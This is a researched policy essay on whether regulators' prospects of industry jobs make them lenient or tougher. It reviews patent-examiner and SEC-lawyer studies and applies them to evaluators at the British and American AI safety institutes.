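# The revolving door between regulators and industry, and what it implies for AI safety institute staff

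## The question, and the difficulty of answering it with data

Officials who oversee an industry often leave government to work in it, usually for better pay. This is part of the revolving door, the movement of people in either direction between a public body and the firms it oversees or those firms' advisers. A company that an official oversees now may have a job to offer later, so the official has to choose how to treat it. Leniency might make an offer more likely, but so might rigour, if the company wants people who are good at the work. A conscientious official may try to ignore the possible job, but may not succeed.

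Junior examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office face a simple version of this choice, because they decide whether inventors get patents and many of them later join the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, put an examiner's pay after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. Examiners and firms know each other's names because the cover sheet on every letter from the office lists both. A supervisor has to sign off on each decision, but supervisors have their own cases and mostly approve the work with little scrutiny, so examiners have room to please a firm they may want to join.

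### Three effects under one name

Arguments about the revolving door often conflate three effects. First, the prospect of a job in industry may change how officials treat the firms that could offer it. Second, people who join government from industry may feel loyal to the former employers they now oversee, or may know those firms' tactics better than anyone else at the agency. Third, former officials influence the office they left when they return to it as lawyers or lobbyists for a firm. Such returns are common. In about 2017, the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business published an overview of the research that cites a count of 789 notices in which former staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, declared that they meant to represent outside companies before the SEC. They filed these notices over five years, some within days of leaving.

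Each effect needs its own evidence and its own remedy. For example, a rule that stops a former official from calling old colleagues does not prevent favours the official does before resigning. The main question here is how officials behave before they leave for industry, and the best-known studies of this contradict each other.

Two accounts of that conduct make opposite predictions. On the rent-seeking hypothesis, also called quid pro quo, officials go easy on possible future employers to win a job. (In economics, "rent" is income gained through favour or position rather than by producing something.) This requires no explicit bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an unspoken understanding, or just a social norm, would produce the same pattern of decisions and do the same damage. On the human capital hypothesis, officials work harder and act tougher, because future employers will pay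 for skill and a lenient record is poor evidence of it. Both could hold for the same official, who might be strict with every firm except the one she hopes to join. A third idea, the regulatory schooling hypothesis, concerns the complexity of the rules more than the outcomes of individual cases.

Regulatory capture is the larger charge that an agency serves the firms it oversees at the expense of the public. The economist George Stigler set out the idea in 1971, and Sam Peltzman later described regulation as politicians trading off the support of companies against the votes of everyone else. Job prospects are one possible route to capture. Tabakovic and Wollmann, in *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, describe the old worry as lax regulation in exchange for lucrative employment afterwards. But lobbying and campaign money could capture an agency whose staff never leave, and leniency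 among a few examiners does not show that a whole patent office is captured.

### Why comparing leavers with stayers is not enough

In 2001 the SEC dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank, and a few months later the SEC's enforcement director took a job at the bank. Chicago Booth recounts the episode as a warning against relying on anecdotes, since the order of events doesn't show that one event led to the other.

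The next step is to compare many officials who left for industry with many who stayed. If those who left had approved more applications or won smaller settlements, the prospect of an industry job might explain the difference, but so might several factors unrelated to the job.

Officials who leave may have differed from their colleagues before any job was in prospect, a difference known as a selection effect. Someone quick, sociable and impatient with procedure, for example, might approve more applications and also tire of government sooner. If law firms hire the ablest officials, on the other hand, leavers will look tougher or more accurate than their colleagues, even if none of them changed their conduct to get hired.

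The human capital hypothesis is hard to confirm. Chicago Booth describes a study by the economist Elisabeth Kempf of analysts at credit rating agencies, who are private employees but stand in a similar relation to the companies they rate as regulators do to industry. Analysts who left for investment banks had issued ratings that needed less adjustment than their peers' ratings did. The banks may have picked the good analysts, or the hope of a bank job may have made analysts work harder. Kempf also found some evidence that analysts performed better when banks were hiring more. This points towards effort, because an analyst's talent doesn't depend on how much banks are hiring.

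Leavers may also have handled different cases from stayers. In a hypothetical office, 90% of strong applications and 50% of weak ones deserve approval. Stayers handle equal numbers of each, while leavers handle 70 strong applications for every 30 weak ones. If every official judges perfectly, stayers approve 70% of their applications and leavers approve 78%. A researcher with only these totals would wrongly conclude that the leavers were lenient.

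Ed deHaan and his colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had been more aggressive than their peers. DeHaan told Chicago Booth that these lawyers might have picked the cases that looked easiest to win, to improve their records, or might have decided not to pursue certain companies. He could not rule this out because no data are available on who chose or received which case.

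The hiring firm's own characteristics further complicate the question. A firm with good inventions and careful lawyers will get many applications approved by any examiner, and it is also the sort of firm that grows and hires. The examiners it hires will have rightly approved many of its applications. Causation may also run the other way. An examiner may approve an application with no thought of a job, and the firm may then offer one because it has formed a high opinion of the examiner.

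Even when data show a real bias towards one party, they may not show the motive. Kimberly Cornaggia and two colleagues found that rating analysts were more generous to municipal bonds from their home states. The generous ratings came from analysts who had moved away, while those who still lived in the state were harsher. Cornaggia thinks happy memories of a place they had left are a more likely explanation than an attempt to secure a job back home.

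### What a convincing study needs

Answering the question requires many similar decisions by the same people. A researcher can then compare how an official treated her future employer with how she treated everyone else whose cases she decided, and with how her colleagues treated that employer. This accounts for her general leniency and the general quality of the firm's cases, but she may still have handled the firm's easier cases. To rule that out, someone other than the official has to assign the cases, ideally almost at random. The researcher also needs career records that link each decision to the official who made it, and that official to her next employer. A later measure of whether each decision was right also helps a great deal, because a decision is only lenient relative to some standard.

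The patent office comes unusually close to providing all this. Tabakovic and Wollmann had data on more than a million applications, including the examiner and filing firm for each. The office sends an application to a specialised unit, then assigns it more or less at random to one of the unit's examiners. Periodic lists of licensed patent practitioners show where former examiners went to work, and the number of citations a patent later receives is a rough measure of its quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann chose the office for its data and say that leniency towards employers may not be its most pressing problem.

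Even with good data, a finding about one agency may not hold for another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) points out that researchers' conclusions vary by agency. For instance, they have linked the revolving door to capture at the patent office, but to cultural bias among the heads of SEC divisions. An AI safety institute differs more from either agency than the two differ from each other.

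### The AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its evaluators are the technical staff who run the tests and judge or report the results. They work on models from frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable systems. These labs are also the obvious next employers for evaluators.

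Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the announcement from the science department (DSIT), says the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. The minister added that the work itself would not change. AISI's website lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in total government backing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute another £120 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, claims the increase as a win for techUK's lobbying.

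AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. The Times reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. An evaluator might multiply their salary by ten by leaving, compared with perhaps double for a patent examiner. But many AISI staff have already turned that money down once, so the institute's hiring partly selects for people willing to forgo it.

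The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses it, set out the plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

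The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller than AISI. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a news analysis from July 2026, puts it at about $15 million for the year because it includes half of a two-year loan. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so by the Times's count CAISI would have thirty-odd people at most. In November the centre had no permanent leader and, according to the Associated Press, had stopped publishing its research, though NIST lists new guidance from the centre on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

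Neither body can license a model, block its release or fine its developer. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to the same view in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to have enforcement powers, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports. The American centre also works through voluntary agreements. NIST's official page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence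 (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, and says it must also guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Capture is harder to recognise when a body's official duties include helping the industry, as the centre's do.

An evaluator does have discretion over how long to keep trying to get past a model's safeguards and how to word the result. The Times reports that AISI's testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT.

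Nobody could repeat the patent study on these decisions, because there are too few evaluators and labs, and AISI keeps much of its research private. Patent applicants also have to go through the patent office, whereas a lab can stop sharing its models. Others can interfere too. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. Even a researcher with full access to the files would therefore struggle to tell whether a gently worded evaluation came from an evaluator who wants a job at the lab or an institute that wants to see the next model.

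## The case that future jobs make officials lenient: patent examiners

The suspicion that officials favour future employers grew out of a broader theory of why regulation so often suits industry. Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation they want, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A single decision may be worth a lot of money to one company and cost each member of the public very little, so the company has far more reason to fight over it. Peltzman argued in 1976 that an industry rarely gets everything it wants, because politicians also need the public's votes. Both economists wrote mainly about politicians, but Tabakovic and Wollmann apply the same reasoning to individual officials, whom a company can reward with a job.

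De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, use a mathematical model to show that a firm may prefer to reward officials with jobs rather than bribes, not only because jobs are legal but also because hiring is public. Other officials learn nothing from a bribe, since it has to stay secret. When a firm hires a friendly official, her former colleagues can see that it rewards people like her and will probably do so again. De Chiara and Schwarz add that the practice can become a norm across the industry. The mildest form of leniency is when an official just avoids annoying someone she will soon ask for a favour. If leniency works like this, investigators will rarely find any record of it, and the only evidence will be the decisions themselves.

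### What an examiner decides

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making or using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for disclosing it. The claims in the application define what the patent would cover. The Wright brothers, for instance, claimed a whole class of flying machines. An examiner usually responds first by rejecting some or all of the claims, with reasons, and the applicant then drops or rewrites them. This exchange can repeat several times, with new fees at each stage. The applicant's lawyer can also ask to discuss the case by phone or in person, and the patent office does not require examiners to record these conversations.

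Almost any application could end in some patent if the applicant kept narrowing the claims, but applicants tend to give up when an examiner insists on claims too narrow to be worth the money. Tabakovic and Wollmann can therefore treat a grant as a rough sign of leniency and an abandoned application as a rough sign of strictness.

William Matcham and Mark Schankerman estimate that 81% of the claims in new patent applications fall short of the standard for a patent, so examiners often have reason to be strict. Their research is forthcoming in *Econometrica* and is presented in the podcast *How well does patent screening work?* Examiners also differ in how strict they are. In *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2003) found that patents from some examiners held up better in court than patents from others.

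Applications go to specialised "art units", which are very narrow. Three units deal with one kind of data storage, and one of the three handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives. Tabakovic and Wollmann claim that assignment within a unit is close to random, citing Righi and Simcoe's finding that examiners specialise in certain technologies but not in more valuable applications, or in ones with longer or shorter claims. An examiner who wanted to please a firm would therefore struggle to do it by picking its best applications, and would have to be more generous with whichever ones she got.

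### Comparing the future employer with everyone else

The July 2024 revision of the study covers 1,023,669 applications from roughly 2001 to 2015, 63% of which ended in a patent. According to the law firm Boult, there were more than 10,000 examiners, around 1,000 of whom left to join law firms. Those who left decided 7% of the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded anyone who had spent more than ten years at the office, since most people who leave for law firms do so after only a few years.

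They set out the problem in one equation:

*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

Here *y* is the protection an examiner gives a firm and *x* is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms stand for her honest opinion of what the firm deserves. *η* covers opinions that may also affect where she wants to work, and *ε* covers the rest. Regulatory capture means that *θ* is greater than zero, so wanting the job is enough by itself to lead to better treatment. But even when *θ* is zero, an examiner who thinks highly of a firm's work may both grant it more patents and want to join it. Most of the study is an attempt to tell these two situations apart.

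Nobody can observe how much an examiner wanted a job, so Tabakovic and Wollmann start by looking at who eventually hired her. After adjusting for the year, the class of invention and the examiner's experience, they find that examiners who left were 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant an application if it came from their future employer.

Some of that gap could come from differences between firms. Harrity & Harrity, which hired 11 examiners, won patents on 88% of its applications, while Finnegan Henderson, which hired 48, won them on 54%. In a simple comparison, any examiner who later joined Harrity would look generous to it. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore add fixed effects, which compare each decision with the usual results for that firm and that examiner. Suppose an examiner grants 5 points more than the office average of 63%, and a firm usually gets 3 points less than average.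 Her expected grant rate for that firm is 65%, and only a rate above this counts as special treatment. The estimate is 11.4 points with fixed effects for firms alone and 8.5 points with fixed effects for both firms and examiners.

The full range, 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, amounts to 12.6 to 17.6% more patents for the future employer. The revision kept the 2018 figures. An earlier draft, *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2017), gave a similar 9 to 11 points. The study had still not been published in a journal at the start of 2026, when Wollmann's CV (2026) listed it as "revise and resubmit" at *American Economic Journal: Policy*, meaning the editors had asked for changes before deciding.

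Examiners who later left were also 4.4 to 4.6 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to grant applications from any firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann hesitate to treat this as evidence of capture because it may only be a selection effect. With the two gaps combined, a firm was about a quarter more likely to get its patent if its application happened to reach an examiner it would later hire.

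The million applications make the main estimate look more precise than it is. Nearly all of them only establish what is normal for each examiner and firm. The estimate depends on the very few cases where an examiner decided an application from her future employer. When Tabakovic and Wollmann drop these cases for a later test, the sample shrinks by only 171. With both sets of fixed effects, the plausible range for the effect is about 3 to 14 percentage points. This is good evidence that leavers treated their future employers better than chance would explain, but it gives only a rough idea of how much better.

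The career records also have a gap, because the lists of licensed practitioners date from 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015. An examiner who left in 2003 and changed firms before 2009 could appear under the wrong employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that practitioners rarely move, and such errors would be more likely to hide favouritism than to create a false appearance of it.

### Could examiners just like some firms more?

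An official's honest preferences may affect both her decisions and her career. A defence procurement officer who thinks Boeing makes the best aircraft might buy from Boeing and later work there, without having bought the aircraft to get the job. Similarly, a patent examiner who admires Google might be more lenient with its applications and later join the company.

Tabakovic and Wollmann reply that examiners rarely go to work for companies like Google. Law firms make more than 90% of the private-sector hires. Even large companies such as General Electric pay outside lawyers to file most of their applications, and the cover sheet on the office's letters names the law firm but not the inventor's employer. An examiner may well prefer Google to Samsung, but is unlikely to have as strong a preference between established patent practices. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018)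 also emphasises this point. It does mean that the favours were one step removed from the inventors. The law firm benefited because a client who got the patent was satisfied and the firm could justify its fees.

A preference for certain technologies is also an unlikely explanation, because everyone in an art unit works on much the same kind of invention. Otherwise, an examiner who likes engines might approve more engine patents and then join a firm that specialises in them. Tabakovic and Wollmann also repeated the comparison using only firms that had hired at least one examiner, in case big patent practices file unusual applications. This removed about 70% of the sample, but the estimates barely changed, at 7.6 to 11.3 points.

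Working relationships are harder to rule out as an explanation. After a few friendly phone calls, an examiner may come to trust a particular lawyer and check the firm's applications less carefully. She may later join the firm because she knows people there, even if she wasn't thinking about a job when she reviewed its applications. Or the firm may notice which examiners have been generous and offer them jobs. In either case, examiners would grant more patents to their future employers, and fixed effects can't remove the pattern because it is specific to one examiner's dealings with one firm.

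It is also unclear why a law firm would want a lenient examiner when it is hiring someone to argue with examiners. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann reply that the firm can judge an examiner's skill from her responses to other applicants as well as to itself, and from interviewing her as it would any candidate. She can also show skill while granting a patent, much as an academic referee can identify a paper's weaknesses perceptively and still recommend it.

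### Neighbouring firms, old colleges and recessions

To look beyond the relationship between an examiner and the firm that hired her, Tabakovic and Wollmann studied firms that could have hired her but didn't. An examiner who wants to work in Chicago can't know years ahead which of the city's law firms will have a vacancy, so she has reason to stay on good terms with several. Surveys suggest that people care most about location when choosing between similar jobs, so Tabakovic and Wollmann used the place where each examiner ended up working as a sign of where she had wanted to go. They then excluded every application from the firm that hired her.

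Examiners who left still favoured firms near their later employers. With fixed effects for examiners and cities, they were 5.0 percentage points more likely to grant an application from another firm in the later employer's ZIP code, and 2.3 points more likely to grant one from a firm elsewhere in the same city. The ZIP code result holds under every set of controls, but the city result is weaker and, in one of the four versions, too small to distinguish from zero.

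This is harder to explain by trust in one lawyer, or by a firm rewarding generous examiners. But almost half of the examiners who left took jobs in the Washington area, close to the patent office's headquarters in Virginia. For them, firms near the later employer were also near where they already lived, and they may have had friends at several of those firms.

The college an examiner attended is a better guide to her preferences, because she chose it before joining the office. The measure excludes law schools, because many examiners study law part-time in Washington while working at the office. Examiners who left tended to find jobs near their old colleges, and they had also granted more patents to firms near those colleges. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann argue that if hometown loyalty were the explanation, the stayers should have shown it too.

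That argument depends on stayers and leavers being equally attached to home. Examiners who miss home may be more generous to firms there and also more likely to move back. Cornaggia and her colleagues saw something like this among rating analysts who had moved away from their home states, which they attributed to affection.

The college result is also small and poorly documented. The table gives distances in miles, but the estimate only makes sense if the unit is something like a thousand miles. If so, an application from a firm a thousand miles further from the examiner's college was about 0.8 percentage points less likely to succeed. The same table lists 952,162 applications for leavers alone, although leavers handled only 7% of the roughly one million in the study. This may be a labelling error, but it needs correcting before anyone relies on the result.

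If examiners are lenient in order to get hired, they should be more lenient when firms are hiring. Private firms hired three times as many examiners in strong years such as 2005 as in weak ones such as 2009. In years of strong private-sector job growth, examiners who left were on average 16 percentage points more likely to grant applications from their future employers. In weak years, the gap was 7.4 points. Affection and friendship can't easily explain this difference, since an examiner's feelings about a place don't depend on the job market.

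In their 2018 summary for VoxEU, Tabakovic and Wollmann wrote that the leniency disappeared in the dot-com bust and the Great Recession. In the revision, they say only that it was weaker, which fits the 7.4 points better. Each year's figure is also very uncertain, because 171 applications over about fifteen years is only about eleven a year. The same test on nearby firms uses more applications and shows a clearer pattern. This test does not use fixed effects for individual examiners, so a change in the kind of person who was about to leave could explain some of the difference. Still, this is the study's hardest result to explain without supposing that examiners were thinking about jobs.

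### The patents that leniency produced

Favouritism matters more if it leads to bad patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested for this by measuring how broad the granted patents were and how many later patents cited them.

A patent's breadth depends on the wording of its claims. A patent on "a folding chair with a steel frame and a cup holder" would cover far fewer chairs than a patent on "a chair". A strict examiner makes the applicant add words like these, so a claim that grows longer during examination usually becomes narrower. Tabakovic and Wollmann tracked the length of each patent's shortest independent claim (one that does not depend on another claim). Examination added about 65 words to it on average, but 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the applicant was the examiner's future employer.

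They also counted how many independent claims the applicant had to give up, but these results are shakier. The average number of independent claims removed during examination is 2.1 in the main text but 0.33 in the appendix. The data contain errors, including long claims that software had split into hundreds of one-word claims. Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge in an appendix to an earlier version that some of the estimates shrink when they limit the influence of extreme values. The future employer's advantage falls from 1.4 claims to 0.4 but remains statistically significant, and all the claims results point in the same direction.

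If an examiner lowers her standard for one firm, the extra patents she grants it should be weaker than the rest, and fewer later inventors should build on them. Tabakovic and Wollmann used citations to measure this quality, and found that patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27% fewer. The table shows this alongside their other results. The ranges reflect different statistical methods and controls.

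| Applicant | Extra chance of a grant (percentage points) | Words not added to the shortest claim | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future employer | 8.5 to 11.9 | 11.5 to 13.9 | 21 to 27% |
| Other firms in the same ZIP code | 4.2 to 7.5 | 4.7 to 8.5 | 6 to 8% |
| Firms elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 | 0.2 to 4.2 | 6 to 11% |

The citation shortfall for future employers is larger than the extra grants alone could cause. Suppose a firm files 100 applications and would normally get 67 patents, but a lenient examiner allows nine more. Even if nobody cited those nine, the average number of citations across all 76 would fall by only about 12%. With the study's highest estimate of leniency, it would fall by about 15%. The citation figures have wide margins of error, so the true shortfall may be closer to 12–15%. If it isn't, the applications these examiners received from their future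 employers must have been weaker than usual, in which case the examiners were more lenient than the grant rates suggest.

Citations also measure a patent's influence, not whether it met the legal standard. Matcham and Schankerman estimate that about a third of abandoned applications contained at least one valid claim, so some of the extra grants may have corrected decisions that would otherwise have been too harsh. Tabakovic and Wollmann considered using court rulings against patents, or disagreements with the European and Japanese patent offices, but found both too rare to use. The patent office has no better measure. In GAO's *Intellectual Property*, Congress's auditors urge the office to adopt measures of patents' economic or scientific value.

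### Evidence from elsewhere

No other team appears to have repeated the study, but recent research on the same office gives a reason for caution. *Limits to Political Capture* (Cuny, Mehta and Zhao, 2025) found that applicants with political connections were slightly more likely to get patents, and that those patents were of lower quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann found the same combination for future employers, but Cuny and colleagues concluded after further analysis that in their case it did not indicate capture. They studied politicians' influence over the office, so their result doesn't contradict the findings about jobs. It does suggest that more grants and fewer citations aren't enough to establish capture, so the argument depends more on the hiring-cycle and location tests.

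Evidence from the US Department of Agriculture, which approves new biotech crops, supports the view that future jobs make officials lenient. *Caught in the Revolving Door* reports that companies got faster approvals shortly before an official left the department to become their in-house lobbyist, but not earlier. This timing is what one would expect if the official already had the job in mind. A long-standing preference for the company should have led to faster approvals sooner.

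The patent data end in 2015, and the job has changed since. *What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means* (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026) reports that the office now has nearly 9,000 examiners, who since October 2025 have had to meet 100% of their production goals instead of 95%. It is unknown whether examiners under these quotas favour future employers more or less than their predecessors did.

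Chicago Booth presented the study as proof of quid pro quo. Tabakovic and Wollmann are more careful in most places. They say the results are consistent with capture, and that leniency may not be the main reason firms hire examiners.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that leavers' patents received 6 to 9% more citations than those of colleagues who stayed, once they separated out the patents for future employers and their neighbours. Leavers may have made better decisions than their colleagues except when a possible employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann are wary of inferring too much from differences between people, but the result is in line with Kempf's on rating analysts and deHaan's on SEC lawyers.

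## The case that future jobs make officials tougher: securities lawyers

A law firm that defends companies against the government has good reason to hire the government lawyer who keeps beating it. She knows how the agency builds its cases and how far it will go in a settlement, and clients will pay for that knowledge. If she wants the job, the best thing she can do is win cases for the agency, which is also her public duty. The agency then gets tougher enforcement at no extra cost. This is the strongest form of the human capital hypothesis, and the best-known evidence for it comes from lawyers at the SEC.

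Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's director of enforcement, defended this view in The New York Times (Wyatt 2012, *Study Questions Risk of S.E.C. Revolving Door*). He said that companies want a former regulator's expertise but also credibility at the agency, which a lawyer who cut corners wouldn't have. If he is right, even an employer that mainly wants influence should avoid lawyers whose former colleagues remember them as soft. JD Supra's *Breaking Study Confirms What I Think* compares the choice to basketball, where a team would rather sign an opponent who scored 30 points against it than one who threw games.

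Khuzami was commenting on an early version of the study later published as *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015). *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), a working paper, gives the fullest account of the theory and the results. It draws on a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, in which an official divides her effort between gaining technical expertise and making useful connections. She does more of whichever employers pay for, so the agency benefits if they pay for expertise. In another version of the model, the official learns nothing that employers need, but they judge her ability by her results. She works harder to impress them, and Che finds that the agency should let officials move to industry even though it loses its ablest people.

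### Following 336 lawyers

SEC investigators look into possible violations, and trial lawyers usually take over once the agency decides to bring charges. The SEC can sue in federal court, go before an administrative judge, or both. It can also refer a case to the Department of Justice for criminal prosecution. Court dockets list the SEC's lawyers but administrative records don't, so deHaan and colleagues could study only cases that went to court.

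The study's sample comes from a list of 865 enforcement actions over accounting misrepresentation. Removing cases from before 1990, cases that never went to court and cases with missing data left 284 civil cases from 1990 to 2007, involving 336 SEC lawyers. By July 2011, 196 of the lawyers (58%) were still at the SEC, 103 (31%) had left for private law firms and 37 (11%) had gone elsewhere. Many cases had several lawyers, so the analysis uses 666 lawyer-case pairs.

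The study measures tough enforcement in three ways. The first is how much money the SEC collected. The law limits the penalty for each violation, but lawyers can seek more by dividing one broad violation into several. The second is whether criminal proceedings accompanied the lawsuit. The third is whether the SEC personally charged the company's chief executive, who is likely to fight harder than the company would and may have influential friends. Winning was not a useful measure because 93% of the cases settled, on terms ranging from near-surrender by the SEC to everything it had asked for.

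deHaan and colleagues also expected a lawyer's incentives to depend on who might hire him. A firm that often defends clients against the SEC has more use for SEC experience, so they counted how many times each firm appeared for the defence in their cases. Latham & Watkins, for instance, appeared six times.

### Which leavers were tougher

Before any adjustments, lawyers who later joined law firms look tougher than their colleagues, and those who joined the busiest defence firms look toughest.

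| Lawyer's later career | Lawyer-case pairs | Criminal proceedings | Chief executive charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the SEC or left for other work | 478 | 42% | 52% |
| Joined any law firm | 188 | 51% | 60% |
| Joined a firm with two or more defences | 59 | 56% | 73% |
| Joined a firm with four or more defences | 33 | 63% | 82% |

Some of this reflects differences between the cases. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for the company's size and finances, the seriousness of the violation, press coverage, the size of the SEC's team, and the lawyer's education and experience. After these adjustments, the lawyers who left for law firms had results similar to the other lawyers', except on damages. When the SEC collected any money, it collected roughly 55% more in their cases, although the plausible range is about 8% to 125%.

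The results are more consistent for lawyers who joined specialist defence firms. According to the working paper, moving from a firm with one defence in the sample to a firm with two goes with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The 28% seems too high, because the regression uses the logarithm of the number of defences, and its coefficient of 0.279 implies an increase of about 28% only when that logarithm rises by a full unit. Moving from one defence to two would imply an increase of something like 12%.

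The evidence about specialist firms also comes from few lawyers. The study assigns a case's outcome to everyone who worked on it, so a future defence lawyer may get credit for a charge that a career official pushed for. The result for chief executives narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and the damages result also misses it if hiring firms are measured by prestige instead of by their number of defences.

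### Effort or ability?

These results could still be a selection effect, with law firms hiring the ablest lawyers. Graduates of elite law schools account for 36% of the lawyer-case pairs among those who left for law firms and 17% among everyone else. Pritchard and Choi (2017) also found that SEC attorneys who performed well were more likely to leave, and more likely to become partners at law firms. They argue that this contradicts the usual suspicion about the revolving door. Their finding suggests that firms reward good work, but it doesn't show that attorneys performed better because they hoped for a reward.

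In reply, deHaan and colleagues point out that if talent alone explained the pattern, the good lawyers who left for other employers should also have had tough records, but only lawyers who joined specialist firms clearly did. The researchers also estimated how likely each lawyer was to leave, and adjusting for that made little difference to the results.

However, a lawyer's enforcement record did not help predict whether he would leave. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the human capital hypothesis, in which a tough record brings job offers. A tough record may still influence which firm makes the offer.

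The working paper also suggests that the distinction between effort and ability may not matter for policy, since the SEC gets tough enforcement either way, but it does matter for proposals to restrict these jobs. A restriction would weaken enforcement if the prospect of a job makes lawyers work harder. If firms simply pick the best people, it wouldn't change anyone's effort, though it might discourage talented lawyers from joining the SEC at all.

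The prospect of promotion within an agency can also make officials tougher. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, Kalmenovitz (2021) studied all SEC enforcement attorneys between 2002 and 2017. Those with stronger promotion incentives took part in more enforcement, particularly against severe misconduct, and in tougher settlements. Kalmenovitz compared attorneys within the same offices and ranks, and used a change in the SEC's pay system that altered salaries for unrelated reasons. An earlier version, *Tournament Incentives and Financial Regulation* (Kalmenovitz, 2018), presents evidence that outside job opportunities do not explain this pattern. Many of the lawyers who stay therefore also have something to gain from being tough, so they are not a neutral standard for judging those who leave.

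### Signs of leniency

At the SEC's Washington headquarters, where the temptation to be lenient should be strongest because lawyers have more contact with senior officials, deHaan and colleagues found some signs of leniency. Outside Washington, cases handled by lawyers who later joined specialist firms were more likely to involve criminal proceedings. In Washington, this difference disappeared. In the working paper, they interpret this as partial support for the rent-seeking hypothesis, but the Washington lawyers who later joined these firms were about as tough as their colleagues there, not clearly more lenient. The other two measures showed no such pattern. About a third of the lawyers in the study worked in Washington, and they were especially likely to leave.

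Damages were also lower when the defence firm employed more former SEC lawyers, though criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives were no less common. Former staff may have influenced their old colleagues, in which case the result has little to do with the ambitions of people still at the SEC. The result also may not be robust, since Wyatt reported in 2012 that the researchers had found no such advantage.

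Chief executives were less likely to face charges in cases that ended within a year of a lawyer's departure for a law firm. The lawyer might have wanted to please a new employer, or eased off because the job offer no longer depended on the next case. deHaan and colleagues compared the same lawyers' earlier and final cases, but had suitable records for only 15. From the earlier cases to the final ones, the share with charges against chief executives fell from 75% to 58%, while the share with criminal proceedings rose from 39% to 62%. Both changes could have been due to chance.

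They found no sign that lawyers went easy on local companies, whose law firms might be their most likely future employers. If anything, local cases handled by lawyers who later joined specialist firms were more likely to involve criminal proceedings. Younger lawyers, who have more of their careers ahead of them, were no different from older ones.

None of the lawyers joined a firm they had faced in these cases, so the study can't test whether they favoured their future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured this for patent examiners.

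### Measuring incentives and oversight

The journal that published the study also published a critical response, *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015). Hayes calls the study interesting and creative, but questions how it measures both revolving-door incentives and regulatory oversight. She thinks its limitations are too great to allow meaningful conclusions.

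Like the patent study, this one measures incentives by where people ended up working. A lawyer who spent years trying to please defence firms but never got an offer counts as a stayer. If such lawyers were lenient, they would make the stayers look softer and the lawyers who did get jobs look tougher by comparison.

Enforcement outcomes are also an imperfect guide to good oversight. The SEC may choose not to seek money from a company because its shareholders were the victims, so a low penalty isn't necessarily lenient. deHaan and colleagues accept this, and analyse the cases with damages separately for that reason. A tougher outcome isn't always better either, since a lawyer who wants publicity might charge a chief executive on weak evidence. deHaan and colleagues argue that the three measures together give a more complete picture, but the measures are barely correlated. The correlation between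 damages and charges against chief executives is about zero, and the other two correlations are only 0.11 and 0.15. Lawyers may have pursued one kind of penalty instead of another, as the working paper suggests, or some of the measures may have little to do with toughness.

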